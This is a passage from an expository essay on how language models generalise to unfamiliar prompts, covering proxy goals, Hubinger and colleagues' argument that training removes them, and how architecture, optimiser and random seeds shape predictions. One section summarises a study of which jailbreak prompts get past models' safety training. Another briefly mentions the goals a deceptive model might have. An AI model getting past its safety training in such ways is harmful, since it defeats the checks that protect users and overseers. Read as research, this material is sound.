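The ideal prediction and the true answer can coincide even on strange prompts. If someone sets out 347 × 28 in a layout that no web page has ever used, nearly any writer who understands the layout will continue with 9,716. The two can still differ if the problem is on a page of a child's homework, where the ideal prediction would give some probability to the wrong answers that children tend to write.

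Later events also show what a forecast should have been. Nobody can check a page dated 2060 yet, but researchers can test a model on events from just after its training data end. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the end date is often unreliable. A model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, and preference data collected later can leak a little more information. The test also assumes that a forecast is the right response. A model that treats every future date as fiction would fail the test, even though it could perfectly predict what the actual sources write.

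Only a convention can make one completion of "abaa" correct, and people don't agree on how to complete it. In a small pilot study, Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 participants three valid strings and asked them to finish impossible ones, including "abaa". About 42% of the valid answers had equal numbers of a's and b's, which is more than the 15% expected from random typing but too few to make equal counts the obvious answer.

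### Errors and unspecified behaviour

There is no standard for continuing "abaa", so a model's behaviour on it is unspecified and can't be wrong. The share of completions with equal counts measures agreement with a rule that researchers chose, and a model that stops immediately has made no mistake by the standard of the second program.

The objection has less force for the prompts that people actually use, because the user is relying on one standard. Someone who wants to know about 2060 needs a forecast, so a plausible short story is an error for that purpose, however closely it matches p(x|s). In a more everyday example from Tong and colleagues, a user of Indian English writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", but in a model's coding data "revert" mostly means "undo". A model that took it to mean "undo" would be consistent with that data but would misunderstand the user's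 request.

Models trained in the same way can also disagree. Mészáros and colleagues trained five copies of each of several architectures on the a-and-b strings, starting from different random seeds. The LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, had practically identical test losses, and all completed ordinary prompts correctly. After impossible prompts, they produced equal counts 38% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between copies was 21 percentage points. If two models conflict on a prompt with a determinate answer, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since copies of one architecture may share a bias.

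Once researchers state a standard for correct predictions, they can measure how far a model departs from it. Tong and colleagues did this for small transformers trained on three kinds of modular arithmetic. Their reference predictor used the exact probabilities where the training distribution supplied them, and a fixed scoring function for instructions that never occurred in training. They moved step by step from a familiar instruction to an unfamiliar one and recorded the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the reference gave to an answer. With 64 worked examples in the prompt, the largest difference averaged 0.10 when the unfamiliar instruction was a quarter of the typical distance between familiar ones, and 0.56 when it was four times that distance. They acknowledge that the training data do not determine which scoring function to use, so another reasonable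 choice could have given different results.

### Telling a proxy from a lack of skill

Sometimes a model fails on an unfamiliar prompt because it can't do the task. Putting the same content in familiar wording can test for this. If the model then answers correctly, it can do the task, and something about the unfamiliar prompt got in the way.

The experiments by Mészáros and colleagues include both situations. In their second language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. The impossible prompts start with a, which breaks the first rule, but a model can still follow the second by making the total number of a's even.

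| Rule to keep | Model | Test loss | Kept on ordinary prompts | Kept on impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| Equal a's and b's | LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Even number of a's | Transformer | 0.277 | 39% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | LSTM | 0.276 | 93% | 86% |

The transformers' 45% in the second language is not a failure to carry a skill over to new prompts, because they did worse than chance on ordinary prompts too. In the first language, both architectures were perfect on ordinary prompts and lost much of that accuracy on impossible ones, as we would expect from a proxy.

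Still, a perfect score in familiar wording may show a narrower skill than it seems to. A model that had learned the second program, which counts only the opening run of a's, would also score 100% on ordinary prompts. It would have no general ability to match counts, so the strange prompts could not have suppressed one. Familiar wording may also let a model recall an answer it has seen, so the test should use new numbers or names.

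Two wordings that seem to ask for the same knowledge may also draw on different parts of the network. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured in two ways what year a model takes it to be. They asked it directly, and they also gave it phrases such as "In 2040 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was a more probable next word than "was" or "were". They then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a small model that the year was 2058. The model said it was 2058, but its verb tenses implied 2030. Across 351 target years, the stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, while the year implied by the tenses matched it 1.7% of the time.

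The reverse also happened when van Adrichem and colleagues edited the model's weights to shift its tenses to 2058. The tenses then implied 2060, but the model still gave the year as 2023. In a larger model from the same family, they found that the tense depended consistently on the tokens of the year in the prompt, but they found no consistent pathway for the stated year. A model could therefore correctly answer a direct question about the date on our 2060 news page and then write the article as though it were 2030. The correct answer would show that the model can use the date in one kind of prediction, but not that it can use it in others.

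Failure in familiar wording also doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), a study of models that predict binary sequences, found that a behaviour can be present in the pretraining data and still be hard to bring out with prompts that people find intuitive. To show that a skill is missing, researchers therefore have to try many wordings, and they may still miss the one that works. They can also keep the unfamiliar wording and add worked examples. Tong and colleagues argue that enough examples in a consistent new notation can identify a task the model already knows. If the errors then disappear, the model had probably failed to recognise the task.

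## The argument that more training removes the proxy

Hubinger and colleagues think that a language model may well learn a proxy such as grammatical correctness early in training. They expect the proxy to be temporary because they consider prediction "simple enough that eventually it should be possible to eliminate the gap" through additional training.

They make this claim in a footnote and don't spell out the steps. To get from there to good predictions on unfamiliar prompts, the argument seems to need four premises:

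1. A proxy costs loss. A model that follows one predicts the training text worse than a model that aims at prediction.
2. Training removes whatever costs loss.
3. Prediction is simple to specify for a model that already has a good model of the world, so prediction is what replaces the proxy.
4. A model that aims at prediction also predicts well on new prompts.

Early training roughly fits this argument. Models first track very short runs of tokens and then longer ones, and *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that the text they generate changes from short, repetitive phrases to longer, more coherent passages. But these early rules are crude and add a lot of loss on almost any text, so they are the easiest proxies for training to remove.

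### Does a proxy cost loss?

A proxy increases loss only where its predictions are wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

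Suppose the players choose at random among the columns that still have room. The rule is then exactly right until a column fills up. After that, the correct probability for each of the other six columns is 1/6, so the rule adds log(7/6), or about 0.15 nats, to the expected loss per move. Training on complete games would therefore penalise it a little. But if every transcript stopped after 999 moves, no column could be full, and the rule would add no loss, however many transcripts we trained on. Given a longer game with a full column, it would still choose an illegal move one time in seven.

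In another footnote, Hubinger and colleagues argue that an agent whose goal isn't prediction must either lose some performance or predict well only as a means to its real goal. In the second case, its good predictions in training would be little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. But they leave out goals that coincide with prediction on all the training text. An agent with such a goal would lose no performance in training, just as the agent that wanted red things lost none in mazes where every door was red.

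The best reply is that web text varies far more than those mazes or the shortened games. A grammatical proxy would need exceptions for language learners' posts, transcripts, poems, lists and program code. With all those exceptions, it might be more complicated than prediction itself.

More varied training text makes it less likely that a proxy will add no training loss, but only in the respects in which the text varies. For example, every page in a crawl dates from before the crawl ended, so adding more subjects or styles cannot distinguish a rule that works only for pages from before that date from a rule that works for pages of any date.

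### Does training remove whatever costs loss?

Rare errors take a long time to correct, and a model with limited capacity may never correct them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. When the biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training was extended to 512 billion tokens and each biography had come up about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily once the biographies' share passed roughly 30%.

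Their explanation resembles the one Huang and colleagues gave for rare features: a model with limited capacity reduces its loss more by using that capacity for something else. Larger models started to learn the biographies when they made up a smaller share of the training data. Dropping some of the biographies or restating them more compactly also helped, because each remaining fact then appeared more often in training.

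A model with 70 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and a much larger one would learn these biographies easily. But the larger model's capacity would also have to hold many rarer facts.

A better reply is that a proxy, unlike an isolated set of facts such as a biography, can cause errors on many kinds of text at once. Suppose it causes an error of 1 nat on each of a million kinds of prompt, and each kind has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Each kind adds little to the average loss, but together they add 10⁻³ nats per token, about ten times the noise in the billion-token test described earlier. A single change that corrected all of them would be well worth making, but gradient descent may not find it. It could instead correct the more common errors one at a time, and the model would still use the proxy for the rest.

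### Is prediction what replaces the proxy?

Hubinger and colleagues' simplicity argument starts from the observation that any model with low loss on web text needs a good model of the world. We can write the length of its shortest description roughly as

length ≈ K(W) + K(R | W)

where K(W) is the number of bits needed to describe the world model W, and K(R | W) is the number of further bits needed to describe the rule R that turns it into outputs. Hubinger and colleagues argue that nearly all the complexity of prediction lies in the first term. Given W, "minimise log loss" is almost trivial to describe. A goal such as satisfying human preferences would need many more bits, because the description has to pick out what human preferences are.

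They developed this argument mainly to compare prediction with the simple long-term goals that a deceptive model might have, but it also applies to proxies. If training favours short descriptions as a simplicity prior does, prediction plus a 20-bit exception would get about a millionth of the weight of plain prediction. This is a good reason not to expect contrived exceptions, such as the swapped answers in Reizinger and colleagues' proof.

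However, some proxies are simpler than the full prediction rule because they leave something out. "Every column is equally likely" is simpler than a rule that also tracks which columns are full. A preference for simpler rules favours this proxy unless the training text contains positions where it fails, so the simplicity argument can't support the premise that a proxy raises the loss.

The argument also assumes that neural networks have an inductive bias toward rules with short descriptions. Training doesn't measure description length, and Reizinger and colleagues found, using strings of a's and b's, that low loss alone doesn't determine which rule a network will learn.

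Even if training produces a model that aims at prediction, the model could be predicting more than one thing, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge. It has to extend its "camera" to cases the training data doesn't determine, such as a future in which no humans are left to collect text, and it needs additional information to choose among the possible extensions. They think the simplest choice is probably a general inductor, the kind of predictor they would like to avoid. They suggest making data collection as straightforward as possible so that the intended camera takes fewer bits to describe. That could make the intended camera more likely, but the training text still wouldn't penalise a model for choosing another camera that fits it equally well.

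### Does aiming at prediction make a model predict well?

A weather forecaster can try hard to predict next month's rain and still get it wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish attempting the right prediction from predicting well. Most of their paper is about getting a model to attempt the right prediction, which they consider important at almost any level of ability. They therefore don't defend the premise that a model with the right aim will predict well on new prompts. Without that premise, removing the proxy need not remove the errors.

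Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. Their best model, trained on random routes, nearly always predicted a legal turn. But the street map they reconstructed from the routes it generated had streets running in impossible directions. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map.

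In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside this model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for that intersection.

The model had trouble using the map in unfamiliar states, such as when a ride had lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test. In them, the internal signal for the taxi's position became much weaker, and the signal for another intersection could drown it out. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A smaller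 model trained on random routes made only about a third as many of these errors, so reducing them did not require more capacity.

The map example concerns what a model knows rather than what it aims at, and Manhattan is much simpler than the web. Still, if a model can have the right map and get its own position wrong, a model could also aim at the right prediction and fail in states it rarely encountered in training.

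### Larger models and changes of wording

If training pushes models towards prediction in general, larger models should depend less on the wording of a question, because they usually reach a lower loss. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench* with multiple-choice questions. They altered the questions without changing the correct answers and recorded the largest fall in accuracy for each kind of alteration, in percentage points averaged over six benchmarks.

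| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

Larger models mostly handled extra characters better, though not every increase in size helped. Typos lowered every model's score by between 6 and 10 points. Most models handled paraphrases well, but another language model had written the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made the questions easier.

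Some of the sensitivity to prompt format that earlier studies reported came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put the same science questions to Google's Gemma 2 model in 12 different templates. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they scored it by the probabilities it gave to the listed options, and 0.005 when another model judged its written answers. Gemma could evidently answer the questions in any template. But the probability scores come directly from its next-token predictions, which changed a great deal with the format.

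Larger models don't always vary less across prompts, either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156, between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2's chat model. The average score went up, but the larger model's scores on its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

All the models in these comparisons were trained as assistants, so any improvement may come from that training and not from next-token prediction. A drop in accuracy after a typo isn't clear evidence of a proxy either, because people who make typos may also make more of other mistakes, and a good predictor of web text would take that into account. The results modestly support the view that larger models generalise better across wordings, but they provide very little evidence about prompts far from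 the training text.

### More passes, more text and wider text

"Additional training" can mean at least three things, and they help different parts of the argument.

| Kind of training | What it adds | What it helps |
|---|---|---|
| More passes over the same text | More practice on prefixes already in the corpus | Removing errors that cost loss, if the model has the capacity |
| Fresh text from the same distribution | Rare prefixes that the corpus happened to lack | Making a proxy costly, and then removing it |
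| Text from a wider distribution | Prefixes that were absent or extremely rare | All four premises, for the kinds of prompt that the new text covers |

More passes over the same text can even strengthen a proxy. A model that recites its corpus has almost no loss on text it has already seen, so memorisation is itself a proxy, and repetition makes it easier to learn. Training on new text removes the advantage of memorising, but prefixes in that text have the same probabilities as before, so the rarest prompts stay just as rare.

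Training on a wider range of text can penalise simple proxies that the old text allowed, and it also trains the model on new situations. The taxi models illustrate this. Vafa and colleagues trained them on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random routes. They then forced detours by giving each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one.

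| Training routes | Tokens | Parameters | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 89 million | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 99% | 100% |

The second model was about 17 times larger than the first and was trained on 14 times as much text, but it handled detours no better. The model trained on random routes, which visit positions that an efficient driver would avoid, handled the detours almost perfectly. It was also trained on nearly three times as much text as the second model, so the variety of its routes may not explain the whole difference. However, Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the board game Othello. After forced moves, a model trained on synthetic games still made almost no illegal moves, while one trained on championship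 games failed immediately.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for language models. It plots loss on general text against loss on test tasks for more than 6,000 saved models. More training or a larger model moved the results along the same curve, while different training data shifted the curve. A Llama model with 417 million parameters had an average task loss of 4.04 after training on educational web pages, but 4.68 and 4.78 after about the same amount of training on two other collections.

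This partly supports Hubinger and colleagues. Models with similar losses on the same training data also had similar losses on the tasks, even when their architectures differed, so they probably had not learned very different proxies. But the tasks were ordinary questions, and models with similar average losses can still give different answers to rare prompts.

How far could more of the same text take a model on other text? Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and fitted this relationship:

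L_other ≈ K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_other|train

L_train is the loss on the kind of text the model trained on, and E_train is the estimated minimum of that loss. K and κ are fitted constants. As L_train approaches its minimum, the first term approaches zero, and the loss on the other text levels off at E_other|train. That limit was often well above the loss a model could reach by training on the other text directly. For models trained on web text with little or no code, better prediction of the web text brought less and less improvement on code.

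The floor is an extrapolation to unlimited data and model size. It also doesn't have to come from a proxy. A perfect predictor of web text would make some errors on a collection of code, because the same prefix can continue differently in each.

Some of the difference can persist even after a model trains briefly on the new text. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained saved versions of a model with 2.8 billion parameters on small amounts of new text and fitted the loss as

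L(p, f) = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pretraining, f is the number of new examples and E is the lowest loss possible on the new text. As p grows without limit, the term with A disappears, but the "transfer gap" G remains. Barnett estimated G at 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of a fictional universe. With unlimited pretraining and 1,000 new examples, his fitted values would leave the loss about 0.1 above its minimum for the mathematics papers and 1.1 above it for the encyclopedia. He kept the model's size fixed, so these numbers don't rule out a smaller gap in a larger model.

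Training on more varied text therefore supports the argument better than training on more of the same text. But the new text also changes which predictions are ideal, and it helps only if its continuations are correct by the standard the user needs.

### What is left of the argument

The argument is most convincing for a large model trained on plenty of fresh, varied text. If a proxy causes errors on many kinds of passage that together make up a noticeable share of that text, training will probably weaken or remove it. For example, an agent that values only correct grammar is unlikely to survive training. A rule that matches all of the training text but fails on similar prompts would usually have to be complicated, so the model will probably also predict well on new prompts similar to its training text.

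The argument is much weaker for prompts that almost never appear in the training text. Rules can disagree on those prompts with almost no effect on the loss, and some of those rules are about equally simple. For example, predicting only text written up to 2022 and predicting text from later years too both count as prediction. A model that had lost every proxy could still follow the first rule and continue a prompt dated after 2022 as a short story when the user needed a forecast. Even if it followed the second rule, it might fail because it had little training on such prompts, like the taxi model late in a long ride.

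## What shapes the predictions that training text leaves open

A trained model gives next-token probabilities after every prompt, even where many different predictions would have produced the same training loss. Its predictions for those prompts depend on its architecture, its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and chance. The chance factors are the random initial weights, the random order of the training text and tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. Researchers can study each influence by changing it and holding the rest fixed.

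### Architecture

Mészáros and colleagues compared the LSTM and the transformer with several other architectures, including Mamba, on six artificial languages. Mamba processes text in order and keeps a compressed memory of it, whereas a transformer can directly access every earlier token. On the language whose strings start with b and contain an even number of a's, Mamba's test loss was 0.274, almost the same as the LSTM's and the transformer's. It kept the even-number rule after 59% of impossible prompts, compared with 86% for the LSTM and 45% for the transformer.

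The transformer also did badly on ordinary prompts, so much of that difference is unrelated to the prompts being impossible. Mamba kept the rule on only 63% of ordinary prompts. The losses can still be close because the rule affects only where a string may end, so ignoring it raises a model's average loss only slightly. Scores on impossible prompts also had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the five copies of the transformer, so some copies must have scored very high and others very low.

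The other languages allow better comparisons. Each impossible prompt breaks one of the language's two rules, and the table shows how often the models still followed the other.

| Rule that a model can still keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's (strings start with b) | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's (all b's come first) | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
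| Equal a's and b's | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Square brackets paired, in any order | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

The nested-bracket language gives the clearest evidence that architecture matters. The LSTM and the transformer had similar test losses (0.266 and 0.273) and kept the rule about equally well on ordinary prompts (96% and 97%). But after a prompt that broke the rule for round brackets, the transformer still matched the square ones 98% of the time, and the LSTM only 54%. In the two languages with equal counts, the transformer kept the rule most often, even though its test loss was slightly higher than the other models'.

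No architecture was best on every language, and the ranking depended on how the researchers generated the completions. The figures above come from always taking the most probable token. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best. They also reported each model's highest accuracy and lowest loss, which may come from different points in training. But changing the learning rate or optimiser did not alter the main pattern, and neither extra layers nor extra attention heads fixed the transformer's trouble with even numbers.

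### Training data and ordinary tasks

Architecture seems to matter much less when models answer ordinary questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained Mamba and the transformer Llama on the same three collections of text. They compared the two models at roughly 420 million parameters each, after about 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training text | Loss on that text, Llama | Loss on that text, Mamba | Average task loss, Llama | Average task loss, Mamba |
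|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 2.90 | 2.90 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4, a general web crawl | 3.17 | 3.17 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Switching architecture changed the average task loss by at most 0.16, far less than switching from educational pages to one of the other collections. Other changes, such as a tenfold difference in learning rate or a context three times as long, had no visible effect on how loss on one kind of text related to loss on another. But the researchers left out most of the models they trained with the original version of Adam because those runs failed to converge.

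*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that, with the training data fixed, "models of the same perplexity obtain the same capabilities" (perplexity is another way to express average log loss). That claim goes further than the evidence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not whether models chose them. Their curves fitted Mamba's loss on a set of hard science questions well, even though Mamba never beat random guessing on them. Averages also hide some differences. On a set of easier science questions, Mamba had a loss of 5.27 and Llama 5.73, although both had a loss of 2.90 on their training text.

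Results on individual tasks are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that lower perplexity does not always improve performance. Even with the same training and validation data, in most cases performance did not follow a predictable trend as models grew.

These findings are compatible with those on impossible prompts. The task questions are in ordinary English, so the training text contains much evidence about how to continue them. The artificial languages contain no examples of what follows an impossible prompt, so predictions there depend more on the architecture.

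### The optimiser

In 2022, Liu and colleagues showed that the training method can change what a model learns without changing its loss. They trained two transformers with the same architecture on text from an artificial grammar, one normally and one with an additional objective designed to harm its performance on later tasks without affecting its loss. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206, but a simple classifier using the models' internal activations identified a grammatical category 89.9% of the time with the normal model and 83.1% with the other.

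The researchers set out to make the second model worse, so the result shows what is possible, not how much ordinary optimisers differ. Most of their tests also used text from the training distribution, but they worked through one case with impossible inputs. The training strings contain equal numbers of left and right brackets, and a small network has to fill in one missing bracket. Counting brackets and combining many random features both solve this training task perfectly. Liu and colleagues proved that the flattest solution uses the counting features, which also let the network measure the imbalance in strings that break this rule. An optimiser biased towards flat solutions would therefore find the method that carries over to those strings.

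More recent work compares Adam with Muon, an optimiser that treats each matrix of weights as a unit and makes the update to it equally strong in every direction the update affects. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with each optimiser, then tested them on web text with added typos. The models trained with Muon predicted this text better for every kind of typo and at both model sizes tested. But the two optimisers were given equal amounts of training instead of being stopped at equal loss, so Muon may simply have produced better predictors overall. The researchers proved an advantage at equal loss only for a one-layer classifier.

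The advantage may not last either. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once pretraining used enough text, models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did better than models trained with Muon after further training on new tasks. Larger models reached this crossover with less text per parameter. How optimisers rank on generalisation therefore depends on how large the models are and how long they trained.

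### Random seeds

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, usually the initial weights and the order of the data. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each size to measure how much retrained models disagree. For a prefix s, their measure is equivalent to

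D(s) = E[KL(q₁(·|s) ‖ q₂(·|s))]

where q₁ and q₂ are the predictions of two models with different seeds, and E averages over pairs of models. They computed it on 4,662 tokens of ordinary held-out text and found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models predict | Disagreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Overall word frequencies, mostly ignoring context | Falls sharply |
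| 256 to 2,000 | Words that depend on context | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Increasingly accurate continuations | Falls slowly, faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models moved closer to the true distribution while moving further from one another. This can happen because they were still far from that distribution and could approach it in different ways.

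Models with low enough loss must make similar predictions on common text. Suppose that two models each have an excess loss of at most ε, and define the distance between two predictions as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which ranges from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average distance between the two models is at most √(2ε). For a kind of prompt that makes up a share d of all positions, the limit rises to √(2ε/d). If ε is 0.02 nats, the overall limit is 0.2, but for prompts that make up less than 4% of positions, the limit is above 1 and so doesn't restrict how much the models can differ.

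The measurements fit this pattern. Models' predictions became similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". Where the next token was rare, their predictions ended up further apart than before training. Untrained models all give nearly uniform predictions, so that initial difference is easy to exceed, but the result shows that different seeds can lead models to predict rare text differently. The smallest models' predictions also differed overall about as much at the end of training as at the start, while larger models reconverged faster.

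Fehlauer and colleagues included a run, seed 3, that probably exaggerates the disagreement at the largest size, 410 million parameters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that the loss for seeds 3 and 4 spiked during training, and that the resulting models' predictions were unusually far from those of the other models.

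Longer training reduces the differences between models on ordinary text but may not remove them. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that differed only in their initial weights or only in the order of their training data. Classifiers could tell which model had written a passage, though this became harder as training went from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) traces one such difference to the random seed used to initialize the model. Even an untrained transformer gives some tokens higher probability than others, and the biases that come from its seed remain detectable throughout training.

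### Similar predictions, different generalisation

Models that agree on training text can still differ in ways that matter later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. Only the seed varied, and all the final losses fell within a 5% band.

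Yang and Park then trained every model on the new task of giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each training example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and most models showed no clear sign of generalising. Models with lower pretraining loss did somewhat better (correlation −0.41), but only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

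Yang and Park tried to find out what the good models had learned by copying it into a poor model in two ways. Training the poor model to match a good model's next-token predictions made their predictions more alike but left accuracy at about 7%. Training it to match the good model's internal activations raised accuracy to about 28%. The good model's advantage therefore came from how it represented the cities, which was barely detectable from its predictions on the pretraining text.

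These differences appeared in a tiny artificial world, and only after training on a new task. But the researchers also saw variation between seeds in real language models. They taught Pythia models separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

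### Which adversarial prompts a model fails on

The largest comparison of this kind concerns prompts written to get past a model's safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 25 versions of a pretraining corpus. For each version, they took three 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained from different seeds. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

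They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. For every pair of models, they then calculated how closely these rates matched across the prompts, with a correction for the small number of samples. The average correlation was

- 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run;
- 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data;
- 0.779 for models from different runs on different data.

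A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The drop between runs appeared with all 25 versions of the corpus and was slightly larger for smaller models, at 0.204 for 150 million parameters and 0.211 for 300 million.

Even repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. When Chang and colleagues did this on one corpus, the repeated runs had a correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The repeated runs had the same initial weights and data order, so their differences came from hardware, software and rounding. In another test, runs that shared only their initial weights or only their data order were no more alike than runs that shared neither.

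The models tested are not base models, so the results don't directly measure next-token prediction after pretraining. The prompts also may not be especially unlikely as web text. Still, repeating the safety training on the same base model made almost no difference, which suggests that the variation comes from pretraining.

A correlation of 0.811 also means that separate runs share many weaknesses. Chang and colleagues picked the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often. A model from another run on the same data failed on those prompts 93% as often. Some prompts are harder for all of these models, whatever the seed.

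### What chance does and doesn't settle

Chance has more influence over which prompts a model fails on than over how often it fails. In the same 150 models, the choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the choice of base model for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the data runs from 12% to 70%), but they indicate a much larger role for the data than the correlations do.

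Near the limit of a model's ability, chance can also decide whether it learns a skill at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that scores from 80 restarts of training on each data mixture formed separate clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also describes a split among models of the same size. Depending on the random seed, some reliably solve a task and others fail entirely, and the share that succeed rises with size. An average over seeds could therefore show a partial ability that no single run had.

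A developer who retrains a model with a new seed can expect some of its errors on unusual prompts to change. Errors that come from the architecture or the data tend to recur in every run. Larger models and longer training make separate runs more alike on ordinary text, but the seed studies cited here only cover models of up to about a billion parameters.

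## Prompts in chat format

A chat application joins the whole conversation into one text before the model continues it. In a simple version, the user's question follows the label "Human", and the text ends after the label "Assistant". What the model writes next is the reply. Assistant models have been trained on many texts like this, but a base model can only treat the prompt as the beginning of some document.

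Before such chatbots existed, very few web pages had this layout, though many looked a little like it, including interviews, play scripts, help-desk logs, forum threads and stories in which someone talks to a computer. These documents continue in different ways, and two labels and a question are not enough to tell them apart.

The ambiguity can resurface even in a finished assistant. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, it replied with many lines of Python. Programs that call Anthropic's models can contain the same labels around the same placeholder, so the conversation could also have been an excerpt from a program.

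### One question, three continuations

Suppose the user asks, "Why are my tomato leaves turning yellow?" A helpful answer would say that the plant may have too much water or too little nitrogen, and explain how to tell which. A forum reply might be "mine did that last year, no idea why, I just pulled them up". The text could also continue with another question, such as whether the yellow leaves are at the top of the plant or the bottom.

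If a correct prediction is what the actual sources would write, it is an average over the kinds of document c that might contain the prompt s:

p(x|s) = Σ_c P(c|s) · p(x|s, c)

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on when someone collected the text.

| Kind of page | Share of pages with this prompt, early crawl | Share, later crawl | Helpful answer | Forum reply | Further question |
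|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk log | 60% | 6% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Forum thread | 40% | 4% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Chatbot transcript | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

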